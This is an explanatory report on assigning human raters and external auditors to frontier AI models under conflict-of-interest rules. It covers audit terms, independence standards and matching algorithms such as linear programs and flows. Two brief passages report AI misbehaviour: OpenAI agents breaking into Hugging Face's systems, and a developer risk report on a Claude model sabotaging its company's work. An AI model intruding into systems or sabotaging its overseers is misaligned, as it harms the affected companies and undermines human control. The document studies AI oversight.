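# Assigning Human Raters and External Auditors to Frontier AI Models Under Conflict-of-Interest Rules

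## Who judges frontier models, and what has to be assigned

Companies that build large AI models rely on people to judge what the models produce, and two groups of outsiders do much of this work. Raters, usually contractors paid by a labelling company, read individual outputs and record a judgement on each. External auditors, which many sources call evaluators or assessors, are organisations outside the developer that examine its models or safety practices. Somebody has to decide which rater or auditor judges what, and exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, meaning a tie that gives them a stake in the result or could reasonably appear to.

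A frontier model is one at or near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance on a broad suite of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) is no more than a year behind the best. This threshold rises as the best systems improve, and people understand the newest models least.

A rater works on items, each either one output or a pair of outputs to compare. A comparison produces a preference label, a record of which output the rater judged better. In a small trial with 15 professional annotators, *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) recorded averages of 38 to 53 seconds per comparison, depending on the answer scale. An audit takes much longer, at least days and often weeks. On 12 March 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models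 for dangerous abilities, published a review of one risk report by the developer Anthropic, 29 days after the date on the report.

Human raters and external auditors differ greatly in the volume of work they do. Anthropic alone ran 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's *Featured Research* page lists five pieces of work with AI companies dated between March and August 2026.

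### From a prompt to a dataset

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA built a public set of preference labels, with enough detail to follow one item through the process.

NVIDIA drew prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations and had two models from a pool of 17 answer each one. Automated filters and manual checks removed harmful content and personal data. Each pair of answers then went to a labelling company. Scale AI recruited and managed the raters for general, science and programming prompts, and Translated did so for prompts in languages other than English. Specialist work required more of raters, namely a relevant degree for science, experience as a software engineer for programming, and fluency in the language for non-English prompts.

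The rater reads the conversation and both answers, which at the dataset's average lengths total about 6,000 characters and take about four minutes to read. The rater then grades the answers on a six-point scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or marks both as invalid. The rater justifies the grade in a sentence or two. Raters may search the web but may not use a language model.

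Three to five raters judge each item independently, meaning that each rater reaches a judgement without seeing anyone else's. The number of different raters who independently judge an item is called its judgements per item, or K.

NVIDIA then dropped any item that at least one rater had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining item, it kept the three grades closest to each other. If those three spanned more than two points, it dropped the item; otherwise it rounded their average to get the final label. For example, grades of 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3 leave 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.67 and give a label of 2. An item with only three grades, −2, 1 and 2, would be dropped because they span four points. This left 40,476 items, graded by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions.

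Agreement among the raters looks very high in the published data, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, quality control and the filtering. Because the filtering removes items on which the raters disagreed, it would raise the figure regardless of their skill.

For *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, Scale AI had at least two people review every annotation before delivery. Reviewers who start from another person's answer may catch slips, but they don't add an independent judgement. Even raters who never see each other's work can share a tendency. In the newer dataset, Scale AI's raters mostly gave firm verdicts, while Translated's ratings clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two companies trained their raters differently, though the prompts in other languages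 may have been easier.

One reason to ask several people is that a single judgment is an unreliable measure even of that rater's own taste. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

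Developers use preference labels mainly for training. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would prefer, then use its scores to steer the language model during further training. Ratings also help rank models. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, a panel of language models decided whether each agent had succeeded. As a check, in-house raters relabelled 75 randomly chosen runs without seeing the panel's verdicts. Some raters work directly on safety. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document released with the model, lists safety evaluation and adversarial testing (attempts to provoke bad behaviour) alongside preference selection, in a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policy documents.

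### From an agreement to a published report

An audit starts with terms for access and payment. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, has published its terms. They build on AEF-1, a standard of minimum conditions from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio asks for a version of the unreleased model as close as possible to the one customers will get. It also asks for a version without safety training or filters, so its staff can measure what the model could do if somebody broke the safeguards. Some developers cover the costs and others pay nothing, but SecureBio accepts no money that depends on the findings.

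The auditor then tests the model by its own methods. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on an OpenAI model from June 2026, SecureBio ran four sets of knowledge questions and three sets of longer tasks such as protein design, and its biologists also questioned the model by hand. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio kept control of the method. Under SecureBio's terms, the developer sees the report before publication and may flag confidential business information for removal, but cannot cut unfavourable results. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's and corrects any errors it finds.

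Some audits involve documents rather than tests. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of its report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging the company's work. METR's published review covers both Anthropic's argument and the passages Anthropic removed from the public version, so readers who cannot see those passages have an outsider's account of them.

Developers use audit results when they decide whether and how to release a model. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes two stages of testing. The developer first tests whether the model crosses a danger threshold, such as substantial help with building biological weapons. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and tests whether they lower the risk enough. At either stage, an outsider can check the developer's tests, try different ones, or supply expertise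 that the developer lacks. A bad result may lead the developer to tighten safeguards or delay the release.

Audits also inform people who cannot inspect the model themselves, such as customers, insurers and governments. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

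Brundage and colleagues reserve "audit" for rigorous outside checks that draw on deep access to non-public information, and they concluded that auditing in that full sense did not yet exist. Most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. Brundage and colleagues counted an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

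### Four quantities

Whoever assigns raters or auditors must decide who is eligible, how much work each may take on, how many judges each item gets, and which items are worth judging.

A rater and an item form an eligible pair if the rater has the skill to judge the item and no conflict rule forbids the match, and the same holds for an auditor and a developer. What counts as skill depends on whose judgement the developer wants. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that in 2022 OpenAI's researchers wanted raters who would stand in for the researchers, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The project behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instead told its 3,603 raters in five countries to give their own opinion and disregard what the company might value. Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that campaigns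 for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the auditing field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, so excluding one auditor matters far more than excluding one rater.

A load limit is the most work that one rater or audit team may take on in a given period. Without one, a few prolific raters can dominate a dataset. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. Limits also protect raters who read violent or disturbing material, since long exposure to it can cause anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress.

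The more judges each item has, the less its result depends on any one person. Replication, in which an outside team reruns the developer's tests, plays a roughly similar role in audits. Replication is expensive, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors seldom repeat everything. They usually choose results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Human raters also need a rule for choosing items, because models can produce far more text than anyone can read. In *RideWay*, the raters disagreed with the automatic verdicts on seven of the 75 runs, all from models in tiers C and D rather than A or B. Seven cases are few, but they suggest that human checks would find more errors if concentrated on those two tiers than if spread evenly.

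These choices constrain one another. Suppose N items need K judgements each, and R raters, all eligible for every item, may take at most L items each. The work fits only if

N × K ≤ R × L

The NVIDIA dataset has 40,476 items and roughly 6,400 raters. With three judgements per item, each rater would judge an average of 19 items, and with five, 32. The real loads were higher because raters also judged items that NVIDIA later dropped. If a new conflict rule excluded half the raters and the limit stayed at 32 items per rater, the remaining 3,200 could supply 102,400 judgements. That is enough for five judgements on each of 20,480 items, or three on each of about 34,100. If every item in the full set had to get the same number of judgements, each would get only two. To keep five on every item, the developer would have to raise the limit to 64 items per rater.

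The inequality also has to hold within each specialism. About 2% of the dataset's non-English items are in Polish. These roughly 180 items need between 530 and 890 judgements, which only people who read Polish can supply, even if many English speakers are available.

Audit teams are also short of time. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its assessment, and then received only four days.

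### What comes from peer review

Much of the mathematics for these problems comes from scientific publishing, where conference organisers have to find referees for every submitted paper. Organisers of small conferences can do this by hand, but *Comparative Analysis of Existing Methods and Algorithms for Automatic Assignment* (2010) points out that the chairs of a larger one would have to know every paper and every referee's field while also keeping workloads even.

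Conference peer review involves almost the same quantities. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018) represents conflicts as a diagram with referees on one side, papers on the other, and a line for each forbidden pair. The method in *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022) rules out such pairs and caps each referee's load. For senior referees, it also adds a penalty that grows with the number of papers assigned, to spread out the work. *PeerReview4All* (2018) starts from a set number of referees per paper and gives priority to the papers that are hardest to match well. Choosing what to judge matters less at a conference, because nearly every submission has to be reviewed.

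A conference has a full list of papers and referees before matching begins, so a computer can work out the whole assignment at once. In model rating, raters come and go and new items keep arriving, so the software has to pick an item for whoever is present without knowing who will log in later. If it gives the only Polish speaker English items, the Polish items stay unrated until a Polish speaker is next available.

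The other difference is authorship. Conference referees often have papers of their own under review, so they can gain by marking down a rival. Organisers also look for conflicts in publication records. *Reviewer assignment problem* (2023), a survey of the field, lists methods that infer a conflict from how closely two researchers are linked through co-authors. Raters for the NVIDIA dataset had no answers of their own in the comparisons, since models wrote both, and a rater usually has no publication record to search. But OpenAI's raters in 2022 wrote example answers for training as well as choosing between model outputs. A developer who mixed such answers into the comparisons would have to assign them to raters who hadn't written them.

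## Which ties count as conflicts of interest

A rater judging their own answer has a stake in the result, and so does an auditor who owns shares in the developer under review. A separate problem arises when a rater or auditor could pass a developer's secrets to a competitor, even if they assess the model fairly.

Developers worry mainly that evaluators will leak their secrets, whereas the main concern of critics outside the industry is that evaluators may have a stake in the verdict. In October 2026 Reuters reported on talks about embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI feared these evaluators would take proprietary information to other companies. Experts objected that the two developers choose who reviews them.

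Financial interests and knowledge of confidential information often need separate remedies. An auditor who sells their shares in the developer no longer profits from a favorable report, but they still remember what they learned on earlier jobs. A confidentiality agreement protects the developer's secrets but doesn't remove the auditor's financial interest.

A cooling-off period, a required wait before someone moves from one job to another, can guard against conflicts of interest or protect a developer's intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues recommend one for people moving in either direction between auditors and the companies they audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists cooling-off periods among the ways to protect intellectual property, along with vetting evaluators and limiting what they can take off site. A contract that only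 stops an evaluator from joining a competitor for a year still lets them take a job with the developer they have just reviewed.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI, one of the two labelling companies behind NVIDIA's preference dataset, also worked for Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. In June 2025 Meta announced it would pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. According to Fortune (2025), Scale intended to keep operating independently. But its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, was moving to Meta to work on "superintelligence", would keep his seat on Scale's board, and planned to take a few Scale employees with him.

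Other developers feared that sharing proprietary data with Scale could expose their strategies to a rival, as Verdict reported, citing Reuters. Raters may see answers from an unreleased model, and their instructions describe what the developer wants from it. A sudden order for thousands of chemistry comparisons would also give a competitor a hint about the next release.

Google, Scale's largest customer, reportedly decided to leave. It had planned to pay Scale $200 million that year and was talking to Scale's competitors, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Google may cut ties with Scale AI after Meta’s $14.3B stake* (Çelebi, 2025). Google declined to comment.

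On 16 June, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had said the company would keep working with Scale and had stressed the value of having a range of suppliers. Three days later, Fortune reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) that a spokesperson had confirmed the phase-out and said Scale met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs. OpenAI had also begun to wind down the work before Meta bought its stake, so its departure is weak evidence that the deal drove customers away. Google's reported plans are better evidence, because so much money was involved and the reports link the decision to Meta's purchase.

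Meta's stake in Scale could also bias verdicts. If Scale's raters compared a Meta model with a rival's, they would be paid by a company that Meta partly owns. A developer can reduce that risk by hiding which model wrote which answer, but this does little to prevent leaks, because the raters and their managers still see the prompts and instructions.

A developer that drops a labelling company loses all of that company's raters at once. Most of them may have no connection with the new owner and may not know which developer's model they are judging. Another supplier can probably recruit replacements for common work such as general English conversation, but for rare languages or advanced science, several labelling companies may depend on the same few people.

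### OpenAI and FrontierMath

An evaluator can also depend on a developer for the money to build a test. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the work.

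In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that Epoch should have been more open. Its agreement with OpenAI had kept it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He also confirmed that OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train models on them.

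Epoch then published more of the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch was preparing another 50 and would give OpenAI the questions without the solutions. If a model had learned answers from the problems OpenAI could see, it should do noticeably worse on these 50.

The episode did not establish that OpenAI had trained on the problems. But few people who read about the score in December knew that OpenAI had paid for the test and held the answers, so most readers could not take that possibility into account. Disclosure would have fixed this, but OpenAI would still have had access to the answers, so Epoch also needed problems whose solutions it kept to itself.

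### What the evaluators' own standard requires

Several evaluators have since agreed on common rules. AEF-1, the standard on which SecureBio bases its terms, came out on 4 December 2025, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. Brundage and colleagues write that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer, and bars pay that depends on the results.

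The evaluators largely wrote these rules for themselves. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, several staff of METR and Transluce, and Miles Brundage helped write AEF-1. They know the practical difficulties better than most people, but they also have an interest in rules their own organisations can meet.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the Forum, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the standard is far too weak. He says its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that the standard requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a competitor of the developer but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. He adds that the evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

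He illustrates the gaps with an invented family. Andy and his sister Ann start an AI company and pitch it to their father as an investment. Andy gives Ann his shares, leaves, and founds an evaluation organisation with money from his father's charity. While he is evaluating his old company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity matching what he gave up. Andy worries that he will lose both the job and any future evaluations unless his report is glowing.

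*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a field in which people move between evaluators, AI companies and the charities that fund AI safety. For example, Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, one of the organisations the paper discusses, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Such a career shows that a rule covering only current jobs and shareholdings would miss much of what connects evaluators to developers, though it doesn't show that anyone's judgement is biased.

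The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published in September 2026 that more than 200 people have signed, sets stricter conditions for embedded evaluators. It rules out evaluators that a frontier developer owns or governs, and those that have "other significant commercial business" with one. It also bans any reward that depends on the findings. Ownership by a developer therefore disqualifies an embedded evaluator, even if the evaluator discloses it. Anyone applying the condition on other business must first decide how much business is significant.

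### Shares, former jobs and consulting

Brundage and colleagues say the person leading an audit should hold no direct equity in the company under review and should disclose indirect conflicts. Everyone else on the audit could hold equity but would have to disclose it.

Direct equity means shares or similar rights in the developer. An auditor holds equity indirectly if, for example, they own an index fund that contains the developer's shares, or shares in another company that owns part of the developer. A ban on indirect holdings would affect many people who are only saving for retirement and who would usually gain very little from a favourable audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting the investment rules that financial auditors already follow.

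Their rule doesn't bar a lead auditor from owning shares in a rival. Someone with a large holding in OpenAI could lead an audit of Anthropic, and might profit if a harsh report led customers to switch to OpenAI. A company choosing a lead auditor would do well to ask about holdings in all frontier developers.

Former employees raise a similar difficulty, because they may have to judge systems they helped to build or criticise recent colleagues. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before such people audit their old employer. They don't specify its length, and they accept that a long one might exclude too many experts. Alternatively, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor on a larger audit led by someone else.

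The hope of a job at a company may influence its auditor as much as a past job there. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare assessors who later join the companies they assessed with regulators who go to work for firms they oversaw. A cooling-off period after the audit would delay the job, but an auditor could still write the report with that job in mind.

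Consulting for a developer gives the whole auditing organisation a conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing its accounts. They say Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between auditing and other services. Without them, an auditor that had helped a developer design its safeguards would have to assess its own work, and would risk losing its consulting fees if it criticised the developer.

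These rules would catch some of the ties in Bak-Coleman's invented family and miss others. Andy has given away his shares, so the ban on direct equity would not stop him from leading. A cooling-off period would stop him if he had left recently enough, and a requirement to disclose financial ties should reveal the money from his father's charity. Ann's shares are harder to deal with because Brundage and colleagues explain indirect holdings in terms of funds and companies, without mentioning relatives. A workable rule would have to specify which relatives count.

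### How much income may come from one developer

An auditor that depends on one client for much of its income may be reluctant to risk losing that client. In other industries, rule-makers have typically set a warning level at 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees coming from one client. Brundage and colleagues cite these figures but doubt that they suit frontier AI, where an auditor has very few possible clients.

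Arithmetic supports the doubt. A firm whose clients all pay the same fee needs at least seven of them to keep each at or below 15% of its fees, and at least ten to keep each at or below 10%. Only six companies signed the White House pledge in September 2026. A firm that audited all six for equal fees, and did no other work, would get 16.7% of its income from each.

Work for other clients would reduce each developer's share of the firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at their lowest level of assurance costs $300,000 to $600,000. Suppose the firm charges each of the six developers $500,000, or $3 million in total. It would need about $333,000 in other fees to meet a limit of 15%, and $2 million to meet one of 10%. A smaller firm with one frontier client paying $500,000 would need total fees of about $3.3 million or $5 million to meet the same limits. The additional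 fees could come from auditing companies outside frontier AI. Selling consulting to the same developers would increase the firm's dependence on them.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to be higher for frontier AI, but they don't propose a number. They ask for stricter independence for audits that offer higher levels of assurance. At the second of their four levels, an auditor should have diversified its income and observed cooling-off periods. At the third, it should not depend on any single client and should keep auditing strictly separate from consulting.

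Limiting the fees an auditor takes from developers does not address its other ties to them. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and tokens, the units in which developers measure model use. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer could make its work much harder by withdrawing them.

There is some evidence that the prospect of future access can influence what evaluators write, even when no fee is at stake. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two groups edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. According to Reuters, they acknowledged that they had also weighed the risk of deterring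 developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this shaped what they wrote and redacted. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to the conclusions had been removed.

### Turning a tie into an instruction

Whoever assigns raters or auditors needs an instruction for each tie, not just a list of worrying relationships. The instruction may be to forbid the pairing, restrict the person's role, cap the share of income that comes from the tie, or disclose the tie and go ahead.

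| Tie | Instruction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A rater wrote one of the answers in a comparison | Forbid the pair | The rater would be judging their own work |
| A rival developer owns part of a labelling company | Forbid pairs involving sensitive items, or change supplier | Google's reported response to Meta's stake in Scale AI |
| A frontier developer owns or governs an embedded evaluator | Forbid the pair | AI Evaluator Forum |
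| An auditor has direct equity in the developer | Bar them from leading; disclose the equity if they serve in another role | Brundage and colleagues |
| An auditor has recently left the developer | Forbid the pair until the cooling-off period ends, or allow a narrow technical role | Brundage and colleagues |
| An auditor sells consulting to the developer | Forbid the pair if the business is significant | AI Evaluator Forum, for embedded evaluators |
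| One developer provides much of an auditor's income | Cap the share | Brundage and colleagues, with no figure settled |
| An auditor holds the developer's shares through an index fund | Disclose | Brundage and colleagues, for lead auditors |

A forbidden pair is the simplest to apply. The assigner strikes it from the list of eligible pairs before the matching starts.

To bar someone from some roles but not others, the assigner has to record eligibility for each role separately. A former OpenAI engineer might be ineligible to lead an audit of OpenAI, but eligible to test one of its security systems and to take any role involving Google. An assigner who recorded only "eligible" or "ineligible" for each person and developer would probably exclude the engineer from all work on OpenAI.

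Whether an auditor stays under a cap on the share of its income from one developer depends on its other income that year. An audit may be acceptable in March but put the developer's share over the cap in October, after another client cancels. The assigner therefore needs forecasts of the auditor's income and a rule for what to do if they are wrong.

Disclosure leaves readers to decide how far to trust the result, without changing who does the work. Readers can do this only if they know where to find the disclosures. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard template for reporting on AI audits, with entries for conflicts of interest, how the auditors were selected, and how they are paid. Brundage and colleagues also suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, so that readers need not rely on each report to mention them.

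### Whether strict exclusion leaves enough auditors

The main objection to strict rules is that they would exclude most of the people who can do the work. Brundage and colleagues write that many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier AI companies, and they fear that excluding these experts entirely could leave too few qualified auditors. Many of the companies are private, so former employees may be unable to sell their shares quickly.

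Brundage and colleagues don't say how many experts hold equity, so readers can't tell how severe the shortage would be. Letting shareholders serve in restricted roles could ease it. Suppose 20 people have the skills to audit a developer, 14 of them own some of its shares, and each audit team needs six people, including a leader. If the rules exclude all shareholders, the other six people can form one team, with nobody in reserve. If shareholders may serve in any role except leader, the same 20 people can form three teams, and only three of the six without shares have to lead.

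This gain depends on the leader actually being in control. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a leader could act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They reply that this could happen under any conflict rules, and suggest that leaders sign their findings, since a signature requirement improved results in financial auditing. But a leader who has to sign may still lack the knowledge to check the work. If the only biologist on a team owns shares in the developer, a leader trained in computer security may have to take the biologist's word. A second biologist without shares, even one who only reviewed the main findings, would be a better safeguard than a signature.

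Restricted roles work best for tasks that someone else can check. A former employee of the developer can be very useful for explaining how its logs are organised, and their colleagues on the audit team can check the explanation against the logs. The same person would be a poor choice to decide whether a dangerous test result is serious enough to report.

Fear of leaks can shrink the pool of auditors too. One measure discussed in the talks Reuters described would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. In such a small field, each exclusive placement would leave fewer evaluators for everyone else. Brundage and colleagues describe less drastic methods from other industries. Companies in a merger, for instance, use "clean teams" of people who may see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict. An auditor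 with enough staff could likewise give separate groups access to different developers' secrets.

Strictly excluding raters with ties causes shortages mainly in specialist work. If only a handful of raters can judge advanced virology, and most have worked for a rival, the developer could let those raters judge older or less sensitive items and reserve the rest for raters without the tie.

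## Matching raters to items under exclusions and load limits

After ruling out every forbidden pair, the assigner still has to choose among the eligible ones. With three raters and three batches of items, they could list every possible plan and compare them. For a dataset the size of NVIDIA's, they need a computer and a precise definition of what makes one plan better than another.

Conference organisers usually score how well each referee suits each paper, then look for the assignment whose pairs have the highest total score. NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, have assigned papers this way, and the conference-management systems EasyChair and HotCRP use the same method, as Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues report in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (2020).

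An assignment plan can be no better than the scores it is based on. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) describes how computer science conferences produce these scores. They combine up to three measures: how similar a paper's text is to the referee's own publications, how far their subject areas overlap, and how keenly the referee bid to review the paper. Organisers choose the formula largely by trying one and checking a few of the resulting assignments. Using data from a workshop and from the AAAI 2022 conference, which had 8,450 papers, Saveski and colleagues found that giving more weight to text similarity led to better reviews. But they measured quality by the referees' own ratings of their expertise and confidence, so the finding depends on referees judging themselves accurately.

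Raters seldom have publications, so a labelling company would have to base its scores on other evidence, such as degrees, language tests, or past accuracy on questions in the same subject with known answers (check items).

### The problem as a linear program

Let sᵢⱼ be the suitability of rater i for item j. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the plan has rater i judge item j, and 0 if it doesn't. The developer has already chosen K, the number of judgements per item, and rater i has a load limit of Lᵢ items, partly to prevent fatigue. The problem is then to

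maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to

- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = K for every item j
- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Lᵢ for every rater i
- xᵢⱼ = 0 for every forbidden pair
- xᵢⱼ is 0 or 1 for every other pair

The first condition gives every item K different raters, and the second keeps every rater within their limit. The third enforces the conflict rules by setting x to zero for every forbidden pair. Setting only the score to zero would not be enough, because a solver could still assign the pair when raters were scarce. *PeerReview4All* gets the same effect by giving a forbidden pair a score of minus infinity.

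Here is a small case. Three raters must each take one of three batches, so K and every load limit are 1. The scores are:

| | Batch A | Batch B | Batch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | forbidden |
| Rater 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Rater 3 | forbidden | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Choosing the best remaining pair each time does not always give the highest total. Here, it gives A to rater 1 at 0.9 and C to rater 3 at 0.6, which leaves rater 2 with B at 0.3, for a total of 1.8. The best plan gives B to rater 1, A to rater 2 and C to rater 3, for a total of 2.2. Rater 1 is only slightly better at A than at B, but rater 2 is much better at A than at anything else, so moving rater 1 off A raises the total.

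If a new conflict rule forbids rater 2 from judging A, only rater 1 can take A, and raters 2 and 3 have to divide B and C. Either division gives a total of 1.8, which is 0.4, or 18%, below the original total. Forbidding rater 2 from judging C instead would not have lowered the total, because the original best plan doesn't use that pair.

To find how much any proposed rule would reduce the suitability of the matches, an assigner can solve the matching problem with and without it. Whether the rule is worthwhile also depends on how much bias or leakage it prevents, which the suitability scores don't measure.

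### Why the answer comes out in whole numbers

Requiring every x to be 0 or 1 makes this an integer program, and large integer programs can take impractically long to solve. If each x can be any number from 0 to 1, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when it is large. This problem always has a best solution in which every x is still 0 or 1, although linear programs in general can have solutions that split the work, for instance by having rater 1 judge half of batch A.

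The three-rater example, before the new rule, shows why. If a plan has raters 1 and 2 each judging half of A and half of B, the assigner can shift some of rater 1's work from A to B, and the same amount of rater 2's work from B to A, without changing either rater's load or either batch's coverage. The total changes by −0.9 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.8 per full batch shifted, a gain of 0.4, so the assigner should keep shifting until rater 1 has all of B and rater 2 has all of A. If this shift had lowered the total, the opposite shift would have raised it and also removed the fractions.

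In a larger problem, the fractions always form a closed loop like this one, or a chain with a rater at each end who has spare capacity. Shifting work along the loop or chain removes at least one fraction without lowering the total, and repeating this removes them all.

The property behind this is total unimodularity. A table of the item and load conditions has a row for each condition and a column for each x, with a 1 where that x counts towards the condition and a 0 elsewhere. Every column has exactly two 1s, one in an item's row and one in a rater's row, so any square block cut from the table has a determinant (a number calculated from its entries) of 0, 1 or −1. A linear program always has a best solution at a corner of the region that its conditions allow. If K and all the load limits are whole numbers, a standard formula gives each corner's coordinates as whole numbers divided by one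 of the non-zero determinants. That determinant is 1 or −1, so the coordinates are also whole numbers.

### The same problem as a flow

Assigners can also treat the matching as a network through which judgements flow. Kobren, Saha and McCallum (2019), in *Paper Matching with Local Fairness Constraints*, set out the construction for conferences. In terms of raters and items, it has four steps:

1. Create a starting point, the source, which supplies N × K units of flow, one for each judgement that the N items need.
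2. Draw a line from the source to each rater, with a capacity equal to the rater's load limit.
3. Draw a line from each rater to each item they may judge. Its capacity is 1, so no rater judges the same item twice, and its cost is the suitability score with a minus sign in front. Forbidden pairs get no line.
4. Draw a line from each item to an end point, the sink, with capacity K.

The computer then looks for the way to send all the flow from source to sink at the lowest total cost. Because the costs are negated suitability scores, this gives the highest total suitability. Each line between a rater and an item that carries a unit of flow is one assignment. Many flow programs need whole-number costs, so Kobren and colleagues first multiply the scores by a large number.

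This method can undo early choices. Starting from the plan built by taking the best pair first, it can cancel rater 1's assignment to A by sending flow backwards along the line between them, then reroute the flow so that raters 1 and 2 swap batches. This raises the total from 1.8 to 2.2. When no rerouting would raise the total further, the plan is the best possible.

Kobren and colleagues used a linear-programming package on an ordinary laptop to solve the plain matching problem for a computer-vision conference with 2,623 papers and 1,373 referees in 47 seconds. At that speed, an assigner who learns of a new conflict can exclude that pair and solve the whole problem again.

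### When no assignment exists

Sometimes no plan satisfies every condition. If rater 1 in the example also had a conflict over batch A, nobody could judge that batch. Other shortages are harder to spot. Suppose instead that raters 2 and 3 could judge only C. A and B would then both depend on rater 1, who can take only one of them, even though there are three raters for three batches and every batch has an eligible rater.

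When each batch needs one rater and each rater takes one batch, a full assignment exists exactly when every group of batches has at least as many eligible raters as batches, as the mathematician Philip Hall showed in 1935. In the last example, the group {A, B} fails this test because its two batches have only one eligible rater.

With load limits and several judgements per item, the condition becomes a comparison of demand and supply. For every group S of items,

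K × |S| ≤ Σᵢ min(Lᵢ, eᵢ(S))

where |S| is the number of items in the group, and eᵢ(S) is how many of them rater i may judge. The left side is the number of judgements that the group needs. The right side is the most that its raters can supply, since each of them can use up their load limit or judge every item open to them, whichever is less.

If all R raters have the same load limit L and may judge every item, they can give each of N items K ratings from different raters as long as R ≥ K and N × K ≤ R × L. Once there are exclusions, total capacity can be sufficient even though the raters eligible for some group of items can't cover it.

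Suppose 180 Polish items need five judgements each, or 900 in all. If 20 raters read Polish and each may judge 32 items, they can supply only 640 judgements. Very high load limits don't always help. Four Polish readers with a limit of 500 items each can supply at most 720 judgements, not 2,000, because each can judge each of the 180 items only once. No item can then have five different raters.

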